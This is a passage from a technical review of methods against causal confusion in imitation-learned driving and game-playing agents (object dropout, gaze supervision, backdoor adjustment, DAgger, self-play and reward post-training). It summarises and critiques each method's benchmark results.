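Ordinary dropout deletes scattered points in the network's feature map, but the neighbouring points usually still reveal the object. OREO first trains a separate network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Patches that look alike tend to get the same code, so a paddle in Pong or a car in a driving game corresponds to a few codes. While the student learns, OREO selects each code with probability one half and deletes every patch that has a selected code.

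Park and colleagues tested OREO, a training method meant to discourage spurious cues, on 27 Atari games with the player's previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, plain cloning averaged 73.2, ordinary dropout 79.0 and OREO 105.6. In the CARLA driving simulator, they trained students on 150 demonstrations and tested them on four tasks with 25 routes each.

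| Share of routes completed successfully | Cloning | Dropout | OREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 75.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Longer route | 16.9% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Longer route with traffic | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |

OREO beat plain cloning on every task. Its lead over dropout on the longer routes was within the spread of the four training runs. The CARLA images had no planted cue, and 150 demonstrations is a small data set, so some of the gain may come from less overfitting. The Atari result is better evidence about causal confusion because Park and colleagues knew that the printed action was a cue the student should ignore.

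Hiding objects at random can also encourage reliance on spurious cues. When OREO deletes the pedestrian from a frame, the label is still "brake", and the student has to predict it from whatever remains. The same problem arises when a privileged teacher reacts to a pedestrian the student cannot see. The deletions are useful only if they reduce reliance on spurious cues more than they increase it.

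### Looking where people look

Human drivers usually look at the things they are responding to, and an eye tracker can record where they look. *Gaze Supervision for Mitigating Causal Confusion in Driving Agents* (Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues, 2024) used such recordings to correct the *Learning by Cheating* model, which learns from a privileged teacher.

That student model seemed to respond to the other cars instead of the traffic light. Without other vehicles nearby, it tended to run red lights or stay stopped after halting at one. It sometimes stopped correctly, then set off when the opposing traffic moved, although its light was still red. Biswas and colleagues blurred parts of the camera image to see which ones affected the model's output. In a frame just before a light turned green, most of the effect came from irrelevant places such as the base of the traffic light.

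They then recorded about 70 minutes of people driving in a virtual-reality version of CARLA. They made two copies of each frame, blurring the regions the driver had looked at in one and everything else in the other. They added a loss that penalised the student unless the first blurring changed its output more than the second did.

| Student | Driving Score on Longest6 | Overlap with human gaze |
|---|---|---|
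| Original | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Further training on actions, including people's | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| The same, with gaze | 9.61 | 0.18 |

The second row separates the effect of gaze supervision from that of the extra recordings. The extra recordings alone did not bring the student's attention closer to people's. Gaze supervision did, and it also improved the driving, but both effects are modest. The overlap is 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the student's attention still falls mostly outside the areas people look at, and the Driving Score is far below what later students reach on similar routes.

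*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses the driver's gaze in training without blurring anything. It averages the activation strength in the image network's last layer at each position to get a rough map of what the network responds to, then penalises the squared difference between this map and a map of the driver's gaze. The gaze map includes glances from slightly earlier and later frames, because people remember what they have just looked at and often look at things shortly before they matter. The student needs no gaze data when it drives.

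For CARLA, the researchers chose ten Bench2Drive tasks that seemed likely to cause confusion and recorded 20 human demonstrations of each. GABRIL improved on plain cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on routes with new combinations of weather and light. The paper's headline figure of 76% compares this improvement with that of the next best method. The researchers trained only one model per method, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

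Their Atari results are more informative. In 15 ordinary games, GABRIL and OREO each raised the average score by 13.0% over cloning. With the previous action printed on the screen, GABRIL's gain rose to 27.1%, while OREO's was 11.3%. Gaze therefore helped most when there was a known cue to ignore. But the researchers apparently added the printed action to the recordings after people had played. If so, the players could not have looked at it, and the test was easier than one with a distraction that people see while playing.

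Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a student is safe from spurious cues if gaze never depends on them and the student's features can be reconstructed from the gaze map alone. They concede that neither condition holds in practice, because people get distracted and a gaze map doesn't contain enough information to drive. They also say they did not design their method, GABRIL, for the copycat problem, since a gaze map shows where to look but not whether to rely on the present or the past.

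Eye tracking cannot be used when the teacher is a program like PDM-Lite. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) replaces the eye tracker with a vision-language model, which marks the important regions of each frame without human effort. The paper reports consistent improvements in CARLA and on real robots, with and without planted cues, and better results than methods that need human gaze.

The vision-language model marks what generally matters in traffic, though, without access to the teacher's reasons. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, a correct map of the visible scene won't include the cause. The paper also warns that its maps can miss changes in objects already in the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a crossing.

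### Adjusting for the driving context

Statisticians can correct for a common cause if they have recorded it. Suppose that other cars in the recordings brake mostly at junctions. A planner may then learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one. If $S$ is the planner's description of the scene, $Y$ the plan and $Z$ the context that influences both, the backdoor adjustment is

$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S=s)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S=s,\, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

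The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, whereas ordinary cloning weights it by how often it occurs with $s$, which creates the spurious link.

In the hazard example, the adjustment needs data on whether a hazard is present. The teacher brakes in 90% of the recorded frames where it was already braking. Adjusting for the hazard lowers this figure to 10%, which is correct because hazards fill 10% of all frames and the previous action has no effect on them. But the student has only its sensor report, and adjusting for that gives 75%, which is still far too high.

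In *CausalVAD*, Tang and colleagues apply the idea to the camera-based planner VAD, without a record of the contexts. They run a trained VAD over the whole training set and sort its internal features into ten clusters for objects, three for map elements and six for the motion of other road users. The cluster centres form a fixed dictionary that stands in for $Z$. They then train a new planner from scratch. At several points in the network, a module estimates how much of a feature the dictionary can account for and subtracts part of that amount. When a car cuts in, the module is supposed to remove the expectation that cars on straight lanes go straight, making the car's sideways movement easier to detect.

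On nuScenes, CausalVAD had an average open-loop error of 0.54 metres, compared with 0.74 metres for VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD. Tang and colleagues also compared straight driving with turns, which are much rarer in the data. VAD-tiny's error was 43% higher in turns (1.07 against 0.75 metres), and CausalVAD's was 25% higher (0.69 against 0.55). This suggests that CausalVAD depends less on the habit of driving straight, although a generally better planner might show the same pattern.

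Their test of the speed reading comes closer to measuring reliance on a cue. Each cell gives the open-loop error and, in brackets, its ratio to the error with the true speed.

| Speed reading | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Half | 3.80 m (5.1) | 2.84 m (5.3) |
| One and a half times | 4.08 m (5.5) | 3.26 m (6.0) |
| Zero | 6.94 m (9.4) | 4.80 m (8.9) |
| 100 metres per second | 18.31 m (24.7) | 6.01 m (11.1) |

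Tang and colleagues conclude that CausalVAD relies much less on its speed input than VAD-tiny does. CausalVAD's errors in metres are smaller in every test, but changing the speed reading increases its error by about the same proportion as VAD-tiny's, except when the reading is an absurd 100 metres per second. The supplement also describes VAD-tiny as having no speed input, which is hard to reconcile with a test that changes its speed.

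The closed-loop results are similar. Both planners were trained only on nuScenes and then tested on Bench2Drive, where CausalVAD had a Driving Score of 49.83 and VAD-tiny had 42.73. When the speed reading was set to zero, CausalVAD's score fell by 64% and VAD-tiny's by 72%.

The main doubt is whether the dictionary contains actual confounders. The backdoor formula is valid only for a context that accounts for the spurious link, but clustering finds any common pattern in VAD's features, whether or not it confounds anything. Tang and colleagues matched the number of clusters to the number of object types, map elements and predicted motions in the data, which is sensible but doesn't show that the clusters are confounders. The dictionary also can't include anything the cameras missed, because it is built from VAD's features. The supplement describes the method as an approximation of the adjustment,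 not a proof that it recovers the causal effect. The method did improve results, but the improvements could come from cleaner features without any causal correction.

### Replacing part of the teacher's path

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame the training labels instead of the inputs. A recorded path contains small deviations caused by driving style or imprecise control, and nothing in the scene accounts for them. A student that tries to fit them anyway may latch on to irrelevant details. Huang and colleagues therefore take part of the training signal from the student's own perception of lanes and traffic, in three steps:

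1. They move each point of the recorded path to the nearest point on the lane's centre line, unless none is close enough.
2. They have the student choose between the current lane and its neighbours, with the lane that the teacher ended up in as the right answer.
3. They penalise any plan that overlaps with another road user's predicted position.

They tested each step on Bench2Drive's merging and overtaking routes. The error in the table is open-loop, and the other two columns give the share of routes driven successfully.

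| Training | Error | Merging | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 m | 16% | 13% |
| Centre line added | 0.78 m | 24% | 26% |
| Lane choice added | 0.75 m | 24% | 44% |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.77 m | 35% | 73% |
| All three steps, no imitation loss | 2.89 m | 31% | 36% |

The last row shows how poorly open-loop error can predict success. Without the imitation loss, the student's paths were more than three times as far from the teacher's, yet it succeeded about twice as often as the student that only imitated. The teacher still had some influence, because the teacher's recorded path determined which lane counted as correct.

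Across all Bench2Drive routes, the full method had a Driving Score of 78.08, compared with 42.35 for VAD. That was a strong result in 2025, though the best students now score well above it. Huang and colleagues credit better causal reasoning for the improvement, but they didn't test this by altering any suspected cue. A direct penalty for predicted collisions should help with overtaking whether or not the student was confused.

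The centre line also corrects only the car's sideways position. The teacher still determines how far along the lane the car should be at each moment, and therefore when it should brake. If the teacher stopped early for a pedestrian the student could not see, the corrected path stops in the same place.

*CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the target differently. It computes where the car would go on an empty road, given its navigation command, the map and its present speed. One part of the planner learns this default path, and another learns how the human driver departed from it because of traffic. The second target leaves out most routine driving, as does the change in action that Chuang and colleagues predict, and what remains is more likely to have a visible reason.

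On the first version of NAVSIM, CausalDrive scored 91.2, compared with 88.1 for the planner it builds on, but it still trails DriveZero's student. On the stricter second version, it led the closest competitor by 2.0 points overall and by 9.9 points in scenes where the human driver had departed furthest from the default.

The split does not remove the inertia problem. At a green light, the default path is to drive off, so when a recorded car stays put, the second part has to predict a large departure from that path. That part also receives the car's own state, so it can still learn that a stationary car usually stays where it is. Wei and colleagues did not test whether it does.

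### Trying out the candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues' own method requires no advance knowledge of the cue. It treats every subset of the student's inputs as a possible set of causes and finds out which subset leads to good behaviour. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, far too many to train a student for each. They therefore train one network for all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big)$$

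Here $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that switches each input in $X$ on or off. During training, the method draws a new $G$ at random for each example. The network also receives $G$, so it can learn a suitable rule for each subset of inputs.

The next stage chooses a subset of the inputs in one of two ways. In the first, the student acts with one subset for a whole episode and records its total reward. A linear model then estimates how much each input adds to or takes away from the reward, and inputs that seem to help are more likely to be included in the next subset. In the second, the teacher labels the situations in which the student's actions differ most from subset to subset, and subsets are more likely to be chosen if they lead to actions that match the labels.

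On MountainCar and Hopper, the first version needed only a few tens of episodes to identify the true causes and come close to the score of a student that had never received the cue. The second version closed only part of the gap, but it did better than DAgger with far fewer labels. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to reach a similar reward on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The second version needs fewer because the labels are used only to choose between rules that the network has already learned. Labels did not help in the Atari games, and De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because agreement with the teacher predicts the score too poorly.

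In the hazard example, the method chooses among four subsets. With the empty subset, the student never brakes. Driving with each subset would quickly show that the sensors alone work best.

The linear shortcut could go wrong here, though. Using both inputs leaves the car stuck, which counts against each of them, so each appears harmful when averaged over the subsets. After one drive with each subset, the linear model would favour using neither. Later drives could correct this, since the method keeps updating its estimates and would try each sensor alone again.

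A more serious limitation is that the inputs have to be separate quantities. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together by a fixed rotation, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used episodes and from −140 to −165 when it used labels. For the Atari games, they first used another network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. The compression itself reduced performance somewhat, and it doesn't guarantee that a cue and a cause end up in different numbers. In Pong the separation seems to have worked, because the numbers the method rejected mostly encoded the printed action and not the ball or the paddles.

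Park and colleagues later applied the first stage, without choosing a subset, to their 27 games. Its average score was 71.7, slightly below plain cloning, and choosing a subset by playing the games raised the score only a little. De Haan and colleagues did not test the method on driving. A simulator would make it feasible to try different subsets, but a street scene contains far more than 50 separate quantities.

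### How the trials compare

The trials differ in whether the student had to act, whom it copied, and whether anyone checked what it was relying on.

| Source | Method | Test | Demonstrator | Check on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Predict the change in action | CARLA, closed-loop | Privileged program | Previous action left in the memory features |
| Park and colleagues | Hide objects | Atari and CARLA, closed-loop | Game-playing program; CARLA recordings | Planted cue in Atari; attention maps |
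| Biswas and colleagues | Gaze, by blurring | CARLA, closed-loop | Privileged program, then people | Overlap with human gaze |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Gaze, by matching maps | Atari and CARLA, closed-loop | People | Planted cue in Atari; attention maps |
| Tang and colleagues | Subtract contexts | Mostly open-loop; Bench2Drive | People | Altered speed reading |
| Huang and colleagues | Lanes and predicted traffic | Bench2Drive, closed-loop | Privileged program | None |
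| Wei and colleagues | Split the path | NAVSIM | People | None |
| De Haan and colleagues | Search over inputs | Games and simple control tasks | Program without extra information | Chosen inputs compared with known causes |

Only Chuang's and Biswas's groups used a privileged teacher, tested the student in closed-loop driving and checked in some way which cues it relied on. Neither group varied the teacher's privileged information, so their trials cannot show whether the remedies work as well when the teacher reacts to things the student cannot see.

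Several of these methods are meant to learn from recordings alone, but engineers still have to decide how strongly to apply them. Recordings are a poor basis for that choice, as Park and colleagues confirmed in Pong, where accuracy on unseen demonstrations did not track the score during play. They avoided the problem by using the same standard settings in every game. Engineers who want to tune the settings have to test the student model by letting it drive.

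Reweighting or hiding inputs cannot give the student information about a pedestrian its cameras missed. Even if training stops the student from relying on its previous action, it may slow a little beside every parked van or ignore the vans. De Haan and colleagues' method adds evidence from the student's own episodes or from new labels, but uses it only to choose among rules learned from the original recordings. If none of those rules covers when a stopped car should move off again, the method will not produce one that does.

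## Training on situations the student reaches itself

A competent teacher almost never stops at a green light for no reason, so its recordings contain few if any examples of moving off from such a stop. The direct way to get them is to let the student drive until it stops, then record what the teacher would do there. DAgger repeatedly collects data this way. Reinforcement learning also lets the student drive, but it scores the results instead of supplying the right action.

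### DAgger step by step

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* sets out the procedure as follows:

1. The teacher drives, and engineers train a first student on the recordings.
2. The student drives. At every step the teacher computes the action it would take, and the computer stores that action as the label, while the car carries out the student's action.
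3. The new frames join all the earlier ones, and engineers train a new student on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineers keep the student that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the student drives badly and may spend a lot of time in situations that a better student would never reach. The teacher can therefore take control for a share of the steps that shrinks each round.

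In the teacher's own recordings, the car is slow because the teacher had a reason to brake, and that reason usually still applies a moment later. When the student drives, the car may be slow because of a mistake. A teacher that decides from the exact state of the road then labels the frame "accelerate", so low speed becomes a less reliable sign that braking is right. The student's mistake works like an intervention because it changes the car's speed without changing the road. In the invented hazard example, the best rule changed once such frames made up about 2% of the data.

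The paper also compares how fast errors can add up. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a drive of $T$ steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step. If a cloned student $\pi$ errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that its teacher $\pi^*$ gets into, then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With enough rounds of DAgger, at least one of the students satisfies

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

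Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single student could achieve over the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most failures that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. In a drive of 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, the cloning bound is 1,000 failures, which allows one at every step. With $u = 5$ and the same error rate, DAgger's bound is 5 plus a constant.

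Both new quantities can be large in traffic. One failure to brake for a pedestrian can ruin the rest of the drive, in which case $u$ grows with $T$. *Supplementary Material for Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning* (2020) points out that the guarantee is then no better than for cloning. $\epsilon_N$ also stays above zero if the privileged teacher reacts to things the student cannot see.

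The DAgger paper includes an early example of a privileged teacher, a planning program with full access to the internal state of the game Super Mario Bros. The student received features of the recent images and its own last six actions. After plain cloning, Mario often stood pressed against an obstacle without jumping. The teacher always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings did not show how to get free from close up, and adding more recordings did not help. Students trained with DAgger reached such spots during training and eventually learned to get unstuck. On average, they covered about 3,000 of a stage's roughly 4,250 units.

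This looks much like a car that stays stopped at a green light. But the paper attributes it only to the missing situations, and the experiment has no student without the six past actions, so the effect of those actions is unknown.

### A teacher that answers for every command

DAgger needs a teacher that can act sensibly in situations it would never get into itself. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen and colleagues built such a teacher for city driving in CARLA. The teacher is a network that receives an exact top-down map, the car's speed and the navigation command. It learned by cloning about four hours of driving by CARLA's rule-based driver. During training, they shifted and rotated the map so the network also learned to return to the lane from a slightly wrong position.

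The network has a separate output for each of four commands (follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight), so the student can learn from four paths in every frame. Halfway through a left turn, for example, it can also learn from the right turn that the teacher would make if the command changed. Chen and colleagues tested learning from all four paths separately from letting the student drive. The table gives success rates on empty streets in a new town with new weather.

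| Source of labels | Labels for every command | Student drives in training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | No | No | 20% |
| Privileged teacher | No | No | 16% |
| Privileged teacher | No | Yes | 64% |
| Privileged teacher | Yes | No | 96% |
| Privileged teacher | Yes | Yes | 100% |

The privileged teacher helped only when it gave labels that the recordings lacked. Letting the student drive added 48 points when each frame had one label, but only 4 points, or one drive in 25, when each frame had four.

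Labels for every command can replace most of the student's own driving here because they also break correlations in the recordings. In ordinary recordings, a car that points left in a junction is nearly always turning left, so the car's angle is enough to predict the path. PlanT 2.0 relied on its car's angle in a similar way when it pulled out into oncoming traffic. Once the same frame also has a path for turning right, the angle is no longer enough. The labels don't help with braking in the same way, because the teacher stops at a red light whatever the command.

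The low scores in the first two rows make the gains look larger than they are. Chen and colleagues recorded smooth driving without added noise, while earlier researchers had added steering noise so that the recordings would show how to correct a drift. Codevilla and colleagues' cloned student, trained with such noise, succeeded on 92% of the same drives. Much of the rise from 16% to 100% may therefore come from practice in getting back to the lane.

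Practice also improves perception. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one network to draw the map from camera images and another to drive from that map. The maps were good on recorded frames but went wrong once the car strayed slightly. Adding steering noise to some of the recordings raised success in the new town from about 31% to about 64%. Better perception can explain this gain without any spurious cue.

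A cloned teacher may also have faults that make its labels less useful. This teacher received the car's speed, and shifting the map did not change that speed, so the teacher could have learned that a stationary car remains stationary. It would then label a stalled student's situation "stay". The fault cannot have been severe, since the teacher completed every route on empty streets in a later version of CARLA.

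### Choosing which frames to keep

Those tests had no traffic. *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Behl and colleagues, 2020) tested DAgger in the dense traffic of the NoCrash benchmark, using the student design of Codevilla and colleagues. Plain DAgger beat cloning from smooth recordings but did no better than cloning from recordings with steering noise. Its success rate began to fall after the second round.

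According to the supplement, one reason is that the frames DAgger collected had nearly the same mix of commands and control actions as the noisy recordings. The student mostly drove straight along its lane, so each round added frames similar to those already in the data.

Prakash and colleagues made two changes. They let the student drive for about 15 hours per round but kept only the frames in which its braking differed most from the teacher's, which came to about two hours in the first round. They also held the data set at ten hours by discarding random frames of the teacher's driving. The table shows the share of successful drives in dense traffic.

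| Frames kept | Training conditions, round 1 | Round 3 | New weather, round 1 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (plain DAgger) | 46% | 36% | 41% | 38% |
| Largest braking errors | 47% | 57% | 25% | 27% |
| The same, in a fixed-size data set | 47% | 58% | 26% | 54% |
| The same, with steering noise in the first recordings | 47% | 63% | 31% | 60% |

The method also made results vary less between training runs. In the new town with new weather, five runs of the full method averaged 27.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Plain DAgger averaged 17.8% and cloning 14.6%, and both varied by more than three points.

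The last row suggests that the student learns to correct sideways drift from steering noise, and learns when to brake from the frames selected for braking errors. These frames are more relevant to causal confusion, because steering noise leaves the link between past and present braking intact.

But the selection could miss the inertia problem. Codevilla and colleagues identified a stalled car by its lack of throttle. If the car isn't braking either, the student's braking matches the teacher's, so the method discards the frame that would have taught the student to move off. The finished student did fail mostly by running out of time, while the cloned student failed mostly by hitting other vehicles. Prakash and colleagues plausibly attribute the timeouts to waiting at red lights and in traffic jams. All their students also learned to predict the car's speed, as in Codevilla's remedy, so we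 cannot tell from the experiments how much DAgger alone reduces stalling.

Choosing frames badly can make a student drive too cautiously. In one experiment, keeping the frames in which the student's output was most uncertain produced data with so much braking that the student often stopped needlessly and timed out.

### Distilling a teacher that learned by self-play

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) use DAgger on a much larger scale. Their simulator draws cars as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, and runs about 50,000 steps per second on one GPU.

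Their teacher is a small network that receives exact positions. It trained for 25 billion steps by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one network drive all the cars. The student then drives every car in the scene from rendered images for 150 million steps. To label a moment, the researchers copy the simulator's state and let the teacher drive on in the copy. The teacher's path is the student's training target.

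To adapt the student to real cameras, its planning component was frozen and only its vision component was retrained. The vision component was trained on pairs of images, a real photograph and a box drawing of the same scene, to produce the same internal features for both. Versions of the student were then tested in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets.

| Training and adaptation | HUGSIM score |
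|---|---|
| Cloning | 18.6 |
| DAgger, student drives one car | 30.1 |
| DAgger, student drives every car | 33.2 |
| The same, but adaptation does not match features | 18.5 |
| The same, and adaptation also changes the planner | 15.8 |

The rise from 18.6 to 30.1 is the clearest evidence so far that driving during training helps a student, because both rows use the same teacher, student design and adaptation to real images. The last two rows show that retraining on recorded images can easily undo the benefit.

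A second benchmark, NAVSIM v2, scores plans first from recorded positions and then from displaced ones. Rowe and colleagues compared their student with one of the same design that had cloned human drivers. Their student scored lower from recorded positions (60.9 against 65.2) but higher from displaced ones (45.5 against 38.4). The two students had different teachers as well as different training methods, but the result is what one would expect if driving during training mainly taught the student to recover.

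Rowe and colleagues also built a stronger student that scores 64 candidate paths and picks the best. It reached 38.5 on HUGSIM, compared with 35.7 for its human-trained counterpart, but did much worse in the hardest scenes (21.6 against 32.5), where it gave way to aggressive drivers and often got stuck. They regard this as caution, and the student's collisions did happen at lower speeds, averaging 1.95 metres per second against 5.27. They don't report testing the student with an altered speed reading, which would help to distinguish caution from a habit of staying put.

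### Rewards after imitation

Many groups now train a cloned student further with reinforcement learning. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines this stage by its goal of good closed-loop behaviour rather than a close fit to recordings. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher labels, so the student can also learn behaviour the teacher never showed, such as slowing down where its view is blocked.

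Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, name causal confusion as a reason for using rewards. The group, which includes engineers from the driving-technology company Horizon Robotics, selected risky moments from recordings of human driving. They rebuilt each one as a cloud of small coloured blobs that a computer can render from new camera positions. A cloned student drives through these scenes and loses reward if it

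- hits another road user;
- hits a fixed object;
- moves too far from the human driver's path;
- points too far away from the direction of that path.

Training alternates between these drives and further imitation of the recordings, which keeps the student's driving style close to a human's. In reconstructed streets it had not seen before, the student collided about a third as often as students trained by imitation alone.

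Fewer collisions do not necessarily mean less causal confusion, and these penalties do little to prevent stalling. The method penalizes distance from the nearest point on the human path, so a car standing still on the path is penalized only if a replayed vehicle hits it. The student's main incentive to start moving then comes from the imitation steps, which use recordings in which low speed is correlated with staying stopped.

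In *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the situations in CARLA that a finished student handled worst. They used rewards to train small add-on networks for those situations, and used the add-ons only where they seemed reliable. On Bench2Drive, TransFuser++'s Driving Score rose from 84.21 to 86.28 and its success rate from 67.26% to 69.54%, a gain of about five routes out of 220, but its success at merging fell.

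The effect was much larger for older, weaker students on difficult routes:

| Student and routes | Driving Score | Route Completion | Infraction Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, overtaking | 28.58 → 47.27 | 54.48 → 83.70 | 0.668 → 0.564 |
| VAD, aggressive drivers or accidents | 44.00 → 41.22 | 58.27 → 85.16 | 0.769 → 0.477 |
| TCP, overtaking | 15.84 → 38.24 | 49.33 → 76.53 | 0.418 → 0.488 |
| TCP, aggressive drivers or accidents | 23.93 → 55.21 | 74.81 → 88.72 | 0.341 → 0.613 |

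VAD got much further along its routes but collected more penalties, as some students did when they copied their teacher's features. TCP got further and collected fewer penalties, so bolder driving cannot fully explain its improvement. Liu and colleagues say the gains come especially where the original student got stuck or had failed to learn a difficult manoeuvre.

The method also raised a planner's score on NAVSIM from 87.0 to 91.6, but that test scored plans on recorded clips. The student's driving did not affect what it saw next, so the result is not evidence about situations the student reaches itself.

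*Lao Siji* (November 2026) describes closed-loop training for openpilot, a driver-assistance model already in production, which could follow a lane but not turn at junctions. Almost all of the gain came from examples of the car correcting its sideways position. Without them, the model performed little better than it had after training on recordings. This is strong, direct evidence that practising recovery helps, but the training dealt only with steering, so it could not have fixed a braking shortcut.

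*X-World 1.6* (2026) presents a company's world model, a network that generates the camera images that would follow from a car's actions. The company has used it to train its driving model with rewards. The company reports that its road testers noticed improvements, but gives no figures from road tests.

### Hidden hazards and simulator shortcuts

DAgger changes which frames the teacher labels, but the teacher still reacts to hazards that the student cannot see. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their student cannot infer some of the teacher's actions when something blocks its view. Their labels may also contain information about the next few seconds, because the target path includes the teacher's reactions to events in the copied simulation.

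Training with rewards avoids this problem but can introduce other shortcuts. In RAD's scenes, the other cars repeat their recorded movements and never react. A student might learn to rely on the gaps that replayed traffic leaves, which don't predict how drivers who respond to it will behave. The rendered images also get worse as the car leaves the recorded path. Partly for this reason, Gao and colleagues end a drive after a collision or a large deviation, but the student could still use milder blurring as a sign that it is off course, and images from a real camera don't contain that sign.

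*OPTED* (2026) warns that long training on rendered images risks overfitting to the simulator. It therefore trains the teacher without rendering and uses rendered images only while the student drives under the teacher's supervision. Rowe and colleagues' box drawings also reduce this risk, because they contain no realistic texture to overfit to, but they leave out weather, debris and unusual obstacles.

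Keeping some imitation limits the side effects of reward training. When Liu and colleagues removed the imitation, their planner became safer but drove too slowly, and its NAVSIM score dropped from 89.7 to 87.9.

### Separating recovery from causal confusion

None of these results shows directly that a student relies less on a spurious cue. Prakash and colleagues come closest, with maps of which parts of the image affect braking. The maps seem to show more attention to the relevant parts of the scene, but they cover only a handful of examples and leave out the speed reading. A student that had only practised recovering from mistakes would also score better. Whether this explains the better scores matters because engineers can teach recovery more easily by adding steering noise to the teacher's recordings.

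A useful experiment would compare two ways of disturbing the teacher while it drives. In some recordings, engineers would push the car sideways, as they already do. In others, they would press the brake at random moments on a clear road, then release it and record how the teacher moves off. These forced stops break the link between low speed and staying still without requiring the student to drive. If they removed most of the stalling and sideways pushes did not, then DAgger probably helps because it breaks the same link.

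Researchers could also test trained students on ordinary recorded frames, with the car in its lane and only the speed reading changed. A different speed should change how far ahead the car plans to travel, but not whether it decides to wait at a green light. Recovery practice alone probably would not make that decision less sensitive to the speed reading.

A third option is to train two students by cloning and two by DAgger, giving the speed reading to one student in each pair. If driving during training only teaches students to recover from mistakes, it should help those with and without the reading about equally. If it also corrects reliance on speed, it should help those with the reading more. Canevaro and colleagues' results on nuPlan fit the second pattern, since reward training helped their planner more when it received the car's speed and motion. But the reward depended on matching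 a human driver's speed, so a speed reading would be useful even if the training did not correct reliance on it. Chen's and Rowe's groups do use privileged teachers, but their ablations vary who drives, not whether the student receives its own speed.
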